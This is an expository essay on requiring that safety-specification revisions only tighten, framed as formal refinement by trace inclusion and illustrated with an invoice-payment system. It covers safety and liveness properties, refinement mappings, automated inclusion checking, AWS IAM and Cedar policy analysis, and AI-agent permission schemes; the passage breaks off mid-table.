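# Tightening-only safety revisions as specification refinement

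## What it means for a revision to tighten a specification

A specification defines what a system may do. Engineers write specifications for railway signals, bank payment software and AI agents with access to somebody's email, and revise them as needs change and mistakes come to light. When a specification is meant to keep people safe, its owners may want assurance that no revision removes protection unnoticed. One way to get this is to require that safety revisions only tighten the specification, meaning that a new version may forbid more than the last one but may never permit anything the last one forbade.

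The rule is open to dispute when stated in ordinary words. For example, if a new version forbids large payments but drops the requirement to log small ones, people could disagree about whether it is tighter. Formal methods, the branch of computer science that treats specifications as mathematical objects, provides an exact definition. A specification is treated as the set of behaviours it permits, and a revision tightens it if the old version also permitted everything the new one permits. This relation is called *refinement*. Computer scientists developed it mainly to prove that a program correctly implements its design, but the same mathematics applies to two successive versions of a specification.

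Suppose a company uses an automated system to answer its invoices. In each round, one invoice arrives for 100, 400 or 900, and the system pays it, asks a human, or refuses. Version 0 of the rules (V0) permits all nine pairs of amount and answer. Version 1 forbids paying an invoice of 900, which leaves eight.

### Behaviours and specifications

A *behaviour* is one complete run of a system, recorded as a sequence of states or events. For the invoice system, a behaviour is an endless list of pairs such as (400, ask). The list is endless because many systems, such as servers and controllers, have no natural last step. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) models every execution as an infinite sequence of states, and repeats the final state for ever when a program stops so that it fits the same format.

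A specification records whole runs because a table of inputs and outputs, though shorter, can't express some requirements. Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, accept that such a table is enough for simple programs, but argue that specifying a complex system requires describing its possible sequences of inputs and outputs as "a set of permitted behaviors". In the invoice rules, for example, "After two refusals in a row, ask a human" is a sensible requirement, but it concerns the order of rounds, which a table of single answers can't capture.

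The same paper separates what an outsider can see of a system from what goes on inside it. A specification of a queue may mention the list of waiting items because that makes the specification easier to write, but it constrains only what goes in and what comes out. The observable record of a run is its *trace*. The invoice trace contains amounts and answers, but not how the system arrived at them. A revision can therefore tighten only what the trace records. A ban on looking up a supplier's nationality removes no traces unless the look-up is recorded in them.

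How finely the record divides time also matters. Abadi and Lamport allow only specifications that ignore *stuttering*, the repetition of an unchanged state, so two clocks can count as equivalent if their displays agree, even if only one has internal ticks. An invoice round is an event rather than a state, so two successive payments of 100 are separate entries and cost the company 200.

A system also determines a set of behaviours, B, with one behaviour for each way its own choices and the arriving invoices could turn out. The system *satisfies* a specification V when V permits every behaviour in B, written B ⊆ V, so it fails if B contains even one forbidden behaviour. Alpern and Schneider use the same test for a single requirement, which they call a *property*. A property is a set of behaviours, and it holds for a program whose behaviours all lie in that set. Properties and specifications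 are therefore both sets of behaviours, though "property" usually means one requirement and "specification" means all of them together.

### Safety and liveness

A safety requirement is that something bad never happens, and a liveness requirement is that something good eventually happens. Lamport introduced the two terms in the 1970s, and computer scientists used them informally. Alpern and Schneider later defined them formally for behaviours modelled as infinite sequences.

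P is a *safety property* if every violation of it shows in some finite trace, that is, if for every behaviour σ outside P there is a number i such that every continuation of the first i entries of σ is also outside P. V1 is a safety property, since any behaviour it forbids contains a first occurrence of the entry (900, pay), and nothing done afterwards makes the behaviour acceptable. Two standard examples from computing are mutual exclusion (two processes never occupy a critical section at once) and partial correctness (a program never finishes with a wrong answer, but it need not finish).

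P is a *liveness property* if every finite trace α can be extended by some continuation β so that αβ is in P. Examples include termination and the guarantee that every request eventually gets service. In the invoice system, "sooner or later the system pays an invoice" is a liveness property. A payment may still come after a thousand refusals, so no finite record can prove a breach.

Adding a deadline can turn a requirement that something happen into a safety property. "The system pays at least one of the first ten invoices" is a safety property under the definition, because any failure is visible after ten rounds. A rule writer who wants an auditor to be able to tell whether a required action happened usually has to set a deadline for it.

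Many requirements are neither safety properties nor liveness properties. For example, "The system eventually asks a human, and it pays nothing before it has asked" combines a liveness property, that the system eventually asks, with a safety property, that it pays nothing before then. A finite trace can violate only the safety property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

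To write any property P as the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, let P̄ be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L contain every behaviour except those in P̄ but not in P. Then P = P̄ ∩ L, because every behaviour in P lies in both sets and every behaviour in both sets lies in P. To show that L is a liveness property, suppose some finite trace α had no continuation in L. Every continuation of α would then lie in P̄ but not in P. Removing these continuations from P̄ would leave a smaller set that still contains P. This set would also be a safety property, because the finite trace α is enough to rule out each behaviour removed. That contradicts the choice of P̄ as the smallest safety property containing P, so L is a liveness property.

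The paper states this in topological terms, with safety properties as the closed sets and liveness properties as the dense ones. The intersection of two safety properties is again a safety property, so when an author starts from prohibitions and adds more, every violation can still be detected in a finite trace. This does not hold for liveness properties. For example, "from some point on the system only pays" and "from some point on the system only refuses" are both liveness properties, since any finite record can be continued in a way that satisfies either, but no behaviour satisfies both. Adding promises one at a time can therefore produce a specification that permits nothing.

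### Refinement, and what survives it

Version V′ *refines* version V when V permits every behaviour that V′ permits, in symbols V′ ⊆ V. Abadi and Lamport define one specification as implementing another when this inclusion holds for their externally visible behaviours. The definition of satisfaction uses the same inclusion. According to a reply in *Regular LTL safety properties as Refinement*, a 2025 thread on the mailing list for Lamport's specification language TLA+, satisfying a property and refining a specification are both, as a first approximation, inclusion of traces.

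A *tightening* is a revision that refines the old version. A *loosening* is a revision that permits at least one behaviour the old version forbade. Every revision is one or the other, and a revision that changes no permission counts as a tightening. A revision that both adds and removes permissions counts as a loosening, however much it removes. Suppose the company revises V1 to forbid the system to ask humans anything, but lets it pay invoices of 900 again. The new version permits six pairs where V1 permitted eight, but it is a loosening because it permits (900, pay), which V1 forbade. If the log is part of the record, the company that banned large payments and dropped the logging of small ones has also loosened its specification.

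The symbols for refinement are easy to misread. *Dependability Engineering in Isabelle* (2021) defines refinement by trace inclusion, with the more refined model having a subset of the traces, and notes that the reversed inclusion sign in its formula is deliberate. *Correct and Efficient Antichain Algorithms for Refinement Checking* (2019) notes the convention behind such reversals, which is that authors often order processes so that the one that restricts nothing is the smallest. In TLA+, refinement is expressed as logical implication from the refined specification to the abstract one. Words are safer than symbols here, and "V′ refines V" means that V′ is at least as strict as V.

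Inclusion also requires that the two versions describe the same observable things. Abadi and Lamport describe a register whose initial value is the integer −3 in one specification and a string of bits in the other. Whether one implements the other has no answer until someone specifies how to read bits as integers. The same problem arises whenever a revision introduces new vocabulary. If a new version of the invoice rules splits "ask" into "ask a clerk" and "ask a manager", someone must specify how the new answers map to the old one before anyone can judge whether the revision is a tightening, and the result can depend on the mapping chosen.

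The main benefit of a tightening-only rule follows from the definitions in two lines. Let V0, V1, …, Vn be a chain of versions, each refining the one before, and let P be a safety property proved for V0, so that V0 ⊆ P.

Vn ⊆ Vn−1 ⊆ … ⊆ V1 ⊆ V0 ⊆ P, and therefore Vn ⊆ P.

Any system that satisfies Vn has B ⊆ Vn, and therefore B ⊆ P.

Nobody has to redo the proof for later versions. The argument can start from any version, though in the invoice example V0 permits everything, so there is nothing of interest to prove about it. Under V1 the largest single payment is 400, so the system pays out at most 4,000 over any ten rounds. That bound also holds for every later version that refines V1.

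*Model-Checking the Implementation of Consent* (2024) applies the result to privacy requirements. It gives an abstract specification and two more detailed ones, one with direct communication and one with indirect, and verifies by machine that each detailed specification implies the abstract one. Both therefore meet any privacy requirement proved for the abstract specification, including those proved later. The paper describes this as a practical benefit, because the abstract specification omits implementation details irrelevant to privacy and is much easier to reason about.

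The tightening-only rule is also no stricter than it has to be. Suppose we require only that every property that holds of the old version V also holds of the new version V′. Taken as a property, V holds of itself, so it must also hold of V′. This means V′ ⊆ V, which is the tightening-only rule. Any loosening therefore removes at least one guarantee that somebody could have relied on.

The proof works for any property P, including liveness properties, as long as the inclusion is between sets of complete behaviours. In practice people often compare only finite traces, and the result then covers fewer properties. *Correct and Efficient Antichain Algorithms* describes this kind of trace refinement as suitable for safety properties but says it does not preserve liveness. According to the TLA+ thread, the usual step-by-step proof method also establishes only the safety part.

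Even for complete behaviours, tightening can also break requirements that concern the set of behaviours as a whole. Computer scientists call these requirements *hyperproperties*, and no single run can violate them. Confidentiality is often a hyperproperty. Suppose some suppliers are secretly under investigation, the record includes this fact, and the rules let the system either pay or ask, whoever the supplier is. A supplier then learns nothing from the answer. Now tighten the rules so that the system must ask about suppliers under investigation and must pay the others. Every remaining behaviour was permitted before, so the revision is a valid tightening, but each supplier can now learn from the answer whether he is under investigation. Removing behaviours can also break the requirement that it be possible for the system to pay someone, which is another requirement on the whole set.

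### Where people want such a rule

Tightening applies most naturally to access policies, since a policy is already a list of what somebody may do. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI agents, whose permissions may shrink automatically during a task but may grow only with explicit approval. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a related scheme by Zhu and Wang, in which the user's stated intent becomes a policy for the session that can reduce the agent's authority but never expand it. Both schemes address what the survey calls privilege drift, where a permission granted for one purpose silently comes to cover another. The survey also found the subject thinly studied, since only 72 of the 435 works it covers deal with authority at all.

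People who maintain such policies also worry that a revision will break something useful. *Agenra* (2026) checks whether a revised list of permissions still lets every declared workflow run to completion. In a corpus of 51 revisions that its authors wrote, the checks certified all 21 that preserved the workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. But a revision can preserve every workflow and still loosen the policy. In one experiment, a revision raised the number of times an agent could send a report. Every workflow could still finish, but the agent could now make a second approved send. *Agenra* therefore evaluates safety and useful completion separately.

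*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes a more ambitious proposal, that AI systems should come with a quantitative guarantee built from three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, including the model's uncertainties. A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a certificate, ideally a proof and otherwise a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues use "safety" in the broad sense usual in discussions of AI and say explicitly that they do not mean Alpern and Schneider's strict sense. Their specifications may include hyperproperties, so the two-line proof would not cover every specification they allow.

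The paper says little about changing the specification and proposes no rule that revisions may only tighten it. It suggests that AI systems could propose new specifications, criticise proposed ones, or generate cases in which two candidates differ. Ideally, collective deliberation would set the criteria for acceptable risk, and outsiders and regulators could audit a specification once it is explicit. The paper also considers deploying a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. It expects that once satisfactory specifications exist, developers will check new AI systems against them at much lower cost, so it seems to assume that systems will change more often than specifications.

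A tightening-only rule would fit the scheme, with some care. The suggestion to generate differences between two candidate specifications is close to what a reviewer needs. If the revision is a tightening, every difference is something the old version accepted and the new one rejects, so a single example of the reverse refutes the claim. But the paper formally defines a specification as a function that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy (the system's way of choosing actions) and a world model, and a system passes if the verifier's result falls in some permissible set. A developer could therefore let more systems through without touching the specification, by changing the world model or widening the permissible set, and a rule that governed only the specification would miss both changes.

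### Six versions of the invoice rules

Suppose the company adopts the rule and keeps revising. Each change could have a decent reason: first a fraud over a large invoice, then one over a medium-sized invoice, a spending freeze, staff complaints about too many questions, and finally a lawyer's advice that the company must not refuse large claims. The result is six versions.

| Version | Newly forbidden | Answers left for 100 | Answers left for 400 | Answers left for 900 | Permitted pairs | Two-round traces |
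|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | nothing | pay, ask, refuse | pay, ask, refuse | pay, ask, refuse | 9 | 81 |
| V1 | paying 900 | pay, ask, refuse | pay, ask, refuse | ask, refuse | 8 | 64 |
| V2 | paying 400 | pay, ask, refuse | ask, refuse | ask, refuse | 7 | 49 |
| V3 | all payment | ask, refuse | ask, refuse | ask, refuse | 6 | 36 |
| V4 | asking | refuse | refuse | refuse | 3 | 9 |
| V5 | refusing 900 | refuse | refuse | none | 2 | 4 |

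These rules apply to each round separately, so any permitted pair may follow any other. The number of two-round traces is therefore the square of the number of pairs. By the same calculation, V0 permits about 3.5 billion ten-round traces and V5 permits 1,024.

Each version permits a subset of what its predecessor permitted. A reviewer who applied the tightening-only rule to the five revisions in turn would have to approve them all, and would be right to. Yet under V3 the system pays nobody, even though it exists to deal with invoices, and under V5 it has no permitted response to an invoice of 900. V5 still contains every endless run in which only invoices of 100 and 400 arrive and the system refuses them all, so it is not an empty set, but the suppliers control which invoices arrive.

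A useless system that refuses every invoice satisfies the specification from V0 onwards. Its behaviours contain only the pairs (100, refuse), (400, refuse) and (900, refuse), and all five versions permit all three. The revisions gradually ruled out better systems, until only systems that refuse every invoice satisfied V4.

The refusing system passes because, as Alpern and Schneider observe, a safety property can never require that something eventually happen. V0 permits the system to pay but does not require it to. *Perspicuity and Granularity in Refinement* (2011) gives the extreme case, in which a system that never enables any operation is an acceptable refinement, because trace refinement requires only that whatever does happen be consistent with the abstract specification. The invoice system must do something, but only because every round in its record has an answer. If the record allowed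 silence as a fourth answer and no version forbade it, a system that never replied would satisfy all six versions.

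## Comparing two versions by trace inclusion

The six invoice versions are easy to compare by eye because they share a vocabulary, each round can be judged separately, and nine pairs of amount and answer cover every case. Real revisions are usually harder to compare because they change definitions, reorganise the text and track different things. A reviewer therefore has to settle several matters before asking whether the new version refines the old one.

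### Fixing what the words mean

A written rule permits a definite set of behaviours only once its terms are defined. Suppose a company's rules forbid its payment system to harm suppliers, and a glossary defines harm as paying a supplier too little or more than thirty days late. A revision that deletes lateness from the glossary is a loosening, because it permits a full payment made 45 days late, which the old version forbade. Comparing only the text of the rule would miss this, since that text has not changed.

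Narrowing a definition can loosen a specification or tighten it. If the system may pay only trusted suppliers, a narrower definition of "trusted supplier" tightens the rule. If a word occurs in both a prohibition and a permission, a new definition can add some behaviours and remove others, and the revision then counts as a loosening. The safest procedure is to replace every defined term in each version with that version's definition, until both texts mention only basic observations such as amounts, dates and answers, whose meanings must stay fixed.

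Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025) deliberately change definitions in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns a task by trial and error. Their specifications combine a formula, such as "reach the goal while staying in the safe area", with a labelling that determines which states of the environment count as the goal and which as safe. Their tool, AutoSpec, can keep the formula and shrink the goal to the part the agent has managed to reach. Every run that reaches the smaller goal also reaches the larger one, so this change tightens the specification. Enlarging the goal would loosen it, again without changing the formula.

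The comparison must also use the same facts for both versions, and the same world model if a rule depends on one. For example, a rule against interns creating files depends on who is an intern. Automating the comparison doesn't remove this requirement. According to the Amazon Web Services guide *Checks for validating policies*, AWS's policy checks use only the information inside the policies, so they can't determine whether an account belongs to a particular organisation. When a revision changes what the specification assumes about its environment, the tightening-only rule needs a different formulation, based on contracts.

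### Finite traces or complete behaviours

Behaviours are infinite, but comparing their finite beginnings gives a necessary condition for refinement. Let pref(V) be the set of finite traces that begin some behaviour V permits. The finite test checks whether pref(V′) ⊆ pref(V). Every refinement passes it, because V also permits every behaviour that V′ permits.

The converse holds if the old version V is a safety property. If the finite test passes and V′ permits a behaviour σ, then every beginning of σ is in pref(V′) and therefore in pref(V), so V permits some continuation of each beginning. Because V is a safety property, it could forbid σ only if some beginning of σ had no permitted continuation, so V permits σ. The result holds for any V′, including one with liveness properties.

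If V is not a safety property, at least one loosening of it passes the finite test. For example, the smallest safety property that contains V has the same finite traces as V but permits at least one behaviour that V forbids. In the invoice example, suppose the old version consists of V1 and a promise that the system eventually pays an invoice, and a revision deletes the promise. Any finite trace permitted by V1 could still continue with a payment, so both versions have the same finite traces and the revision passes the test. But the revision permits the system to refuse every invoice.

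Many specifications consist of a *state machine*, which defines the starting states and the permitted steps, plus liveness conditions. Comparing only the state machines is simpler but can raise a false alarm. Suppose a new version's step rules forbid any payment after a refusal, and its liveness condition requires a payment eventually. Together they rule out a refusal before the first payment, although the step rules alone allow it. If the old version explicitly forbids refusing before the first payment, the new version refines it, but comparing only the step rules would make the early refusal look newly permitted.

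Abadi and Lamport call a specification *machine closed* if its liveness conditions add no prohibitions of this kind. They prove that if a machine-closed new version refines the old one, its state machine also refines the old state machine, provided the old state machine has only finitely many hidden choices consistent with any finite trace. Under these conditions, if the new state machine does not refine the old one, the revision is a loosening.

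The proviso about hidden choices is needed because they can add a liveness property to a state machine. Abadi and Lamport give the example of a machine that picks a hidden number, counts up to it and stops. It can count to any number, but it can't count for ever. A new version that counted for ever would pass the finite test but still be a loosening. If a state machine has finitely many hidden choices, its observable behaviours always form a safety property.

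### Steps that change nothing observable

Two versions may also divide the same activity into different numbers of steps, so the comparison has to ignore stuttering. Lamport and Merz (2020), in *Prophecy Made Simple*, give the example of a clock that shows hours and minutes. The clock takes 59 steps that change only the minutes between two changes of the hour, and a specification that includes only the hour must allow those steps as stuttering.

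The same applies if a new version of the invoice rules makes the system consult a fraud list before each answer. If the trace doesn't record consultations, the reviewer should ignore those steps. But a tool that compares states could mistake the second of two identical payments for a stuttering step. Including the round number in the state prevents this, because the state then changes in every round.

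Accepting stuttering means that a deadline can't be a number of steps, since any number of empty steps may come in between. It has to refer to something observable, such as rounds or minutes. A system may also stop altogether, which Lamport and Merz represent as stuttering for ever. A specification made up only of starting states and step rules permits this. To forbid it, the rule writer has to add a liveness property, and the finite test is then no longer enough.

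### Versions that track different things

A specification often uses internal variables to describe what the system must do. Suppose V requires the system to ask a human after two refusals in a row, and uses a counter to track consecutive refusals. When the counter is at 0 or 1, the system may give any answer. A refusal adds one to the counter, and any other answer resets it to 0. At 2 the system must ask, which also resets the counter. The new version V′ requires the system to ask after every refusal, and keeps only a flag that is on when the last answer was a refusal.

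The two versions share no internal variables, but we can relate them by mapping "flag off" to a count of 0 and "flag on" to a count of 1. The table lists every step that V′ permits and the corresponding step in V.

| Step in V′ | Answer | Corresponding step in V | Does V permit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| off to off | pay or ask | 0 to 0 | yes |
| off to on | refuse | 0 to 1 | yes |
| on to off | ask | 1 to 0 | yes |

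The flag is initially off and the counter is initially 0, so the starting states also match. Every behaviour of V′ is therefore a behaviour of V, and we proved this without reasoning about infinite sequences. No state of V′ corresponds to a count of 2, because V′ never permits a second refusal in a row.

Such a translation is called a *refinement mapping*. Abadi and Lamport require it to meet four conditions:

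- It leaves the observable part of each state unchanged.
- It takes every starting state of the new version to a starting state of the old one.
- It takes every step of the new version to a permitted step of the old one, or to no change.
- It takes every behaviour of the new version to one that satisfies the old version's liveness conditions.

The conditions other than liveness are much easier to check because they concern single states or steps rather than whole behaviours. Lamport and Merz point out that steps need checking only from states the system can reach. In their example, the check fails in a state where a list of numbers contains something that isn't a number. They rule out such lists by first proving an *invariant*, a statement that is true in every reachable state.

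Wayne's *Specification Refinement* gives an example of a revision that fails. Two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) each add one to a shared counter. In the abstract version, a thread adds one and finishes in a single step. In the detailed version, it reads the counter in one step and writes the new value in another. Wayne's mapping treats a thread that has read but not written as not having started. The model checker, a program that searches the possible runs, found one in which both threads read 0 and then both write 1. The counter ends at 1, whereas the abstract version always ends at 2 if both threads finish. When Wayne added a lock, so that only one thread at a time could read and write, the detailed version became a valid refinement.

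Wayne also warns that when a mapping fails, the mapping itself may be wrong, so a failure does not prove that the revision loosens the specification. Under a tightening-only rule, though, it seems reasonable to ask whoever writes the revision for a working mapping. They know best how the new variables correspond to the old ones, and checking a mapping is easier than finding one.

Sometimes no mapping exists even though the new version refines the old. Authors can then add *auxiliary variables* to the new version, which change nothing observable but make a mapping possible. Lamport and Merz use three kinds:

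- A *history variable* records the past. They describe two versions of a system that outputs the average of the numbers received so far. One keeps the whole list, and the other keeps only the sum and the count. Nobody can recover the list from the sum and the count, so a mapping from the shorter record to the longer one needs a history variable that stores the list.
- A *prophecy variable* predicts the future. Abadi and Lamport describe a system that displays ten arbitrary values. One version chooses all ten before displaying any, while the other chooses each value as it displays it. The observable behaviours are the same, but a mapping to the version that chooses early has to know the later values in advance.
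- A *stuttering variable* adds empty steps. It is needed when the old version takes more steps than the new one to do the same thing, as with a clock that internally counts seconds.

According to the notes published with Abadi and Lamport's paper, Jim Saxe found a simple example that history variables couldn't handle, and Lamport devised prophecy variables in response. The paper proves that history and prophecy variables are enough to make a mapping possible if the specifications meet certain conditions. Lamport and Merz report that they never managed to define the original kind of prophecy variable for a realistic example. They propose a simpler kind, which predicts which of several actions will happen next. They also sketch a proof that suitable auxiliary variables always exist, given a sufficiently expressive language. However, the proof in effect stores an entire behaviour in the specification,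 which they concede defeats the purpose of reasoning step by step.

Wayne has seen little industrial use of refinement, partly because detailed specifications are long and, as a rule of thumb, get exponentially harder to verify as their length grows. He is mainly discussing how to refine a design into working code. Successive versions of a rulebook are usually about equally detailed, so comparing them may be easier.

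### Checking inclusion by machine

V′ refines V if no behaviour is both permitted by V′ and forbidden by V:

V′ ∩ (complement of V) = ∅

A program can check trace inclusion when both versions are *finite automata*, which are state machines with finitely many states and labelled steps. It builds an automaton for the complement of V, runs it alongside the automaton for V′, and searches for a behaviour that both accept. If it finds one, the revision is a loosening and the behaviour is a counterexample. If it finds none, the revision is a tightening. The invoice versions need only one state each, so the search has to consider only nine pairs.

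Building the complement can take a lot of computation. In a *nondeterministic* automaton, the same finite trace can lead to several different states. V forbids a trace only if every possible run on that trace fails, so the complement has to track every state V could be in. If V has n states, the complement may need up to 2ⁿ states, one for each set of V's states. That is more than a million when n is 20. Automata for infinite behaviours can need still larger complements.

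*Efficient reduction of nondeterministic automata with application to language inclusion testing* (2017) puts trace inclusion in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable in memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, though the time may grow exponentially. Inclusion between nondeterministic automata is also known to be as hard as any problem in PSPACE, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every input.

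The running time depends mostly on how the old version is written. If it is deterministic, so that each finite trace leads to at most one state, the program follows only one state of V at a time. For safety properties, the search then takes time roughly proportional to the product of the two automata's sizes. Nondeterminism in the new version adds little time. Each new version becomes the old version in the next comparison, so it is worth keeping every version deterministic where possible.

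*Simulation* is a faster but less complete check. Wayne describes refinement as a game in which one player makes a move that the new version permits and the other must answer with an equivalent move that the old version permits. If the second player can always answer, the old version simulates the new one, and the new version is a refinement. A program can compute simulation in polynomial time. According to the 2017 paper, this is true even of *fair* simulation, which takes liveness conditions into account.

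A failed simulation does not rule out trace inclusion. Suppose the old version decides before the first round whether to pay every invoice or refuse every invoice, asks a human in the first round, and then acts on its decision. The new version is the same except that it decides after the first round. Both permit exactly the same traces. In the simulation game, however, the second player has to commit to paying or refusing before the first player has chosen, so the first player can win by choosing the opposite. A prophecy variable that predicts the choice would solve the problem. A reviewer can therefore run simulation first and use the full inclusion check only if simulation fails.

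### Rules about single requests

Access policies usually judge each request separately, so a reviewer doesn't need to compare sequences, only to check whether the new policy permits any request that the old one forbids. An SMT solver can often do this check. It takes a logical formula about numbers, text and other data, and either finds values that satisfy it or proves that none exist. Any values it finds describe a request that the revision newly permits, while a proof that none exist shows that the revision is a tightening. Progent, the permission system for AI agents, also uses a solver to check changes to its policies.

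In November 2023, AWS introduced a commercial check of this kind for the policies that determine who may do what in a customer's AWS account. *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* lists one use as detecting changes that make policies "more permissive than their previous version". A tool called Zelkova translates both versions of a policy into logic and passes the comparison to several solvers.

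AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* gives an example in which the existing policy lets users start and stop a virtual machine only if its owner tag matches their name. The new policy grants the same two actions but omits the owner condition. It is shorter and mentions no new action, but it lets users stop other people's machines, so the check returns "FAIL".

Sometimes the solvers can't settle whether a policy grants new access. AWS fails the check in these cases, which it describes as rare, and reports the statement responsible so that somebody can review it by hand. This is the right default for a tightening-only rule, because the time lost when a harmless revision fails matters less than passing a loosening, which would remove the protection the rule exists to provide. When a policy passes, AWS claims "a high degree of assurance", rather than certainty, that it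 grants no new access.

To enforce a tightening-only rule, a team using this check has to compare each new policy with the version currently in force. One of AWS's examples instead automatically compares every proposed change with a fixed reference policy that sets the maximum permissions. This keeps policies within that maximum but allows a later revision to loosen an earlier one. A team could remove a permission in March and restore it in June, and both revisions would pass if the reference allowed the permission.

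Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) designed the policy language Cedar around this kind of analysis. Cedar denies every request that no policy permits, and a policy that forbids a request always overrides one that permits it. Adding a prohibition or deleting a permission can therefore never loosen a set of Cedar policies, so a revision made up only of such changes can be checked without a solver.

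Rewriting a policy is riskier. The paper's example is a to-do list application with two original policies. One lets every user create lists and see the lists they own, and the other forbids interns from creating lists. Somebody replaces both with a single policy, intending to keep the same permissions. The solver finds that Aaron, an intern, could see the lists he owned under the original policies but can't under the new one, because it bars interns from both actions. Limiting the exception for interns to creating lists fixes the mistake.

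The faulty rewrite would pass a tightening-only rule because it removes permissions and adds none. Its author would find the mistake only by also running the comparison in the other direction, which lists what the old version permitted and the new one forbids. It makes sense to run both comparisons on every revision, to check that it is valid and to let the author compare what it removes with what he meant to remove.

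Cedar's analysis always gives an exact answer. Cutler and colleagues achieved this partly by restricting the language and partly by changing what they give the solver. For example, groups in Cedar can contain other groups, but never in a circle. Without this restriction, the solver can report an impossible case, such as two teams that each contain the other. Stating the restriction for all groups makes the problem undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. They therefore state it only for the people, groups and resources that the policies refer to, and prove on paper that this is enough. In their tests, translating and solving a question took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

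The comparison covers all possible data about users and groups, so it doesn't depend on who is an intern today. But it assumes that both policies are evaluated on the same data. In the paper's example, a user called Andrew shares a list with the interns, and Aaron can then read it. The policies haven't changed, but they now permit more. A rule about policy revisions doesn't cover changes like this, so an organisation that wants to prevent them also has to restrict who may edit the data.

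### Revisions that are tightenings by construction

The methods so far compare two finished versions. AutoSpec instead makes only changes that its authors have already proved to be tightenings. Ambadkar and colleagues represent a task as a graph whose points are regions the agent has to reach and whose connections specify where it may travel in between. When the agent performs poorly on a connection, AutoSpec tries four kinds of change:

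- shrinking the target region or the area in which the agent may travel
- adding an intermediate region that the agent has to visit on the way
- restricting the region from which the agent starts
- adding a route through another region already in the graph

The paper proves that all four are tightenings. This is fairly obvious for the first three, since they only add demands. Adding a route is also a tightening, despite looking more like a loosening, because the agent must stay within the area permitted for the original connection throughout the detour. Any run that takes the detour therefore also satisfies the original requirement to get from one region to the other within that area.

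AutoSpec is meant to help agents learn. In one experiment, the goal included a blocked room that the agent couldn't escape. After AutoSpec removed that room, the agent's success rate rose from 15 to 85 per cent. But the tool needs successful runs to learn from. It could not compute any refinement when the learning algorithm spread its attempts too thinly to complete some connections even once.

Ambadkar and colleagues also argue that no algorithm for refining specifications can both propose only valid refinements (soundness) and find one whenever one exists (completeness). They rely on Kaminski and Katoen's result that, in sufficiently general environments, no algorithm can always decide whether an agent's strategy reaches a region with a given probability. This result concerns whether an agent satisfies a specification, so it does not show that comparing two given specifications is undecidable.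 For example, if a revision shrinks a rectangular safe area to a rectangle inside it, a reviewer can confirm the tightening without knowing anything about the agent.

### Fewer permissions can still be a loosening

Suppose someone proposes replacing V1 with W, which forbids paying invoices of 100 and 400 but permits paying invoices of 900. W is a loosening because it permits (900, pay), which V1 forbids. This is true even though W has more prohibitions than V1 (two instead of one) and permits fewer pairs (seven instead of eight) and fewer traces over ten rounds (about 282 million instead of about 1.07 billion).

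| | V1 | W | Permitted by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers for 100 | pay, ask, refuse | ask, refuse | ask, refuse |
| Answers for 400 | pay, ask, refuse | ask, refuse | ask, refuse |
| Answers for 900 | ask, refuse | pay, ask, refuse | ask, refuse |
| Permitted pairs | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Most the system can pay in ten rounds | 4,000 | 9,000 | 0 |

The last row shows that W breaks the bound of 4,000 that V1 guaranteed. V1 doesn't refine W either, because V1 permits paying 100 and 400 and W doesn't, so the two versions are *incomparable*.

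Incomparable revisions are common. Of the 512 possible sets of permitted pairs, half contain (900, pay), so replacing V1 with any of these 256 would be a loosening. But all of them except V0 also forbid something that V1 permits, so whoever proposed one could truthfully point to a new prohibition.

A reviewer who finds a newly permitted behaviour doesn't have to reject the whole proposal. Permitting only the behaviours that both versions permit always tightens the old version, so the company can adopt W's new prohibitions while keeping V1's. The result is V3, which forbids all payment. Anyone who wants to permit paying invoices of 900 has to propose that separately and justify it as a loosening.

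## Stating the rule for programs with preconditions and postconditions

Engineers often specify one operation at a time instead of a whole endless run. They write a *precondition*, which describes the states in which the operation may start, and a *postcondition*, which describes the states in which it must finish. One round of the invoice system fits this format because it starts with an amount and finishes with an answer. The *refinement calculus* is a set of laws for deciding when one such specification refines another. Under these laws, a tightening may make the postcondition harder to satisfy, but it may only make the precondition easier.

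Ralph-Johan Back invented the refinement calculus in his 1978 PhD thesis. Back and von Wright (1997), in a draft of their 1998 textbook *Refinement Calculus*, recall that the topic attracted little interest until about 1987, when Carroll Morgan and Joseph Morris began publishing their own versions. Back and von Wright credit Morgan's *Programming from Specifications* (1990) with showing that the calculus works on practical programming problems.

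### Weakest preconditions

The calculus is based on a definition from Dijkstra's *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* (1975). For a program S and a condition R on the final state, the *weakest precondition*, wp(S, R), holds in exactly those starting states from which S is certain to terminate in a state that satisfies R. It is the weakest because any other condition that guarantees the same outcome implies it.

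Suppose a program pays an invoice by subtracting its amount a from the balance b, written b := b − a, and the company wants the balance to stay at zero or above. For an assignment, we find the weakest precondition by substituting the new value into the desired result:

wp(b := b − a, b ≥ 0) = (b − a ≥ 0) = (b ≥ a)

The payment is therefore safe exactly when the balance covers the invoice.

If a program can choose between several actions, the weakest precondition has to account for all of them. When a program may either pay or refuse, no starting state guarantees a refusal, even if the program refuses in every observed run.

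### Specifications as unwritten programs

Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner (1988), in *On the Refinement Calculus*, treat a specification as a program that nobody has written yet. Their *specification statement* x:[pre, post] means "starting in a state that satisfies pre, change only x, and finish in a state that satisfies post". The variables before the colon form the *frame*, which lists everything the program may change. The weakest precondition of the statement is

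wp(x:[pre, post], R) = pre ∧ (∀x. post ⇒ R)

The first part, pre, is needed because the statement guarantees nothing when it starts in a state where pre is false. The second part requires R to hold for every value of x that post allows, because we can't know which of these values the eventual program will produce.

In the invoice example, let a be the amount and x the answer. The table gives each version as a specification statement. The third column gives the condition on a under which that version guarantees that the system does not pay.

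| Version | Specification statement | wp(version, x ≠ pay) | wp(version, false) |
|---|---|---|---|
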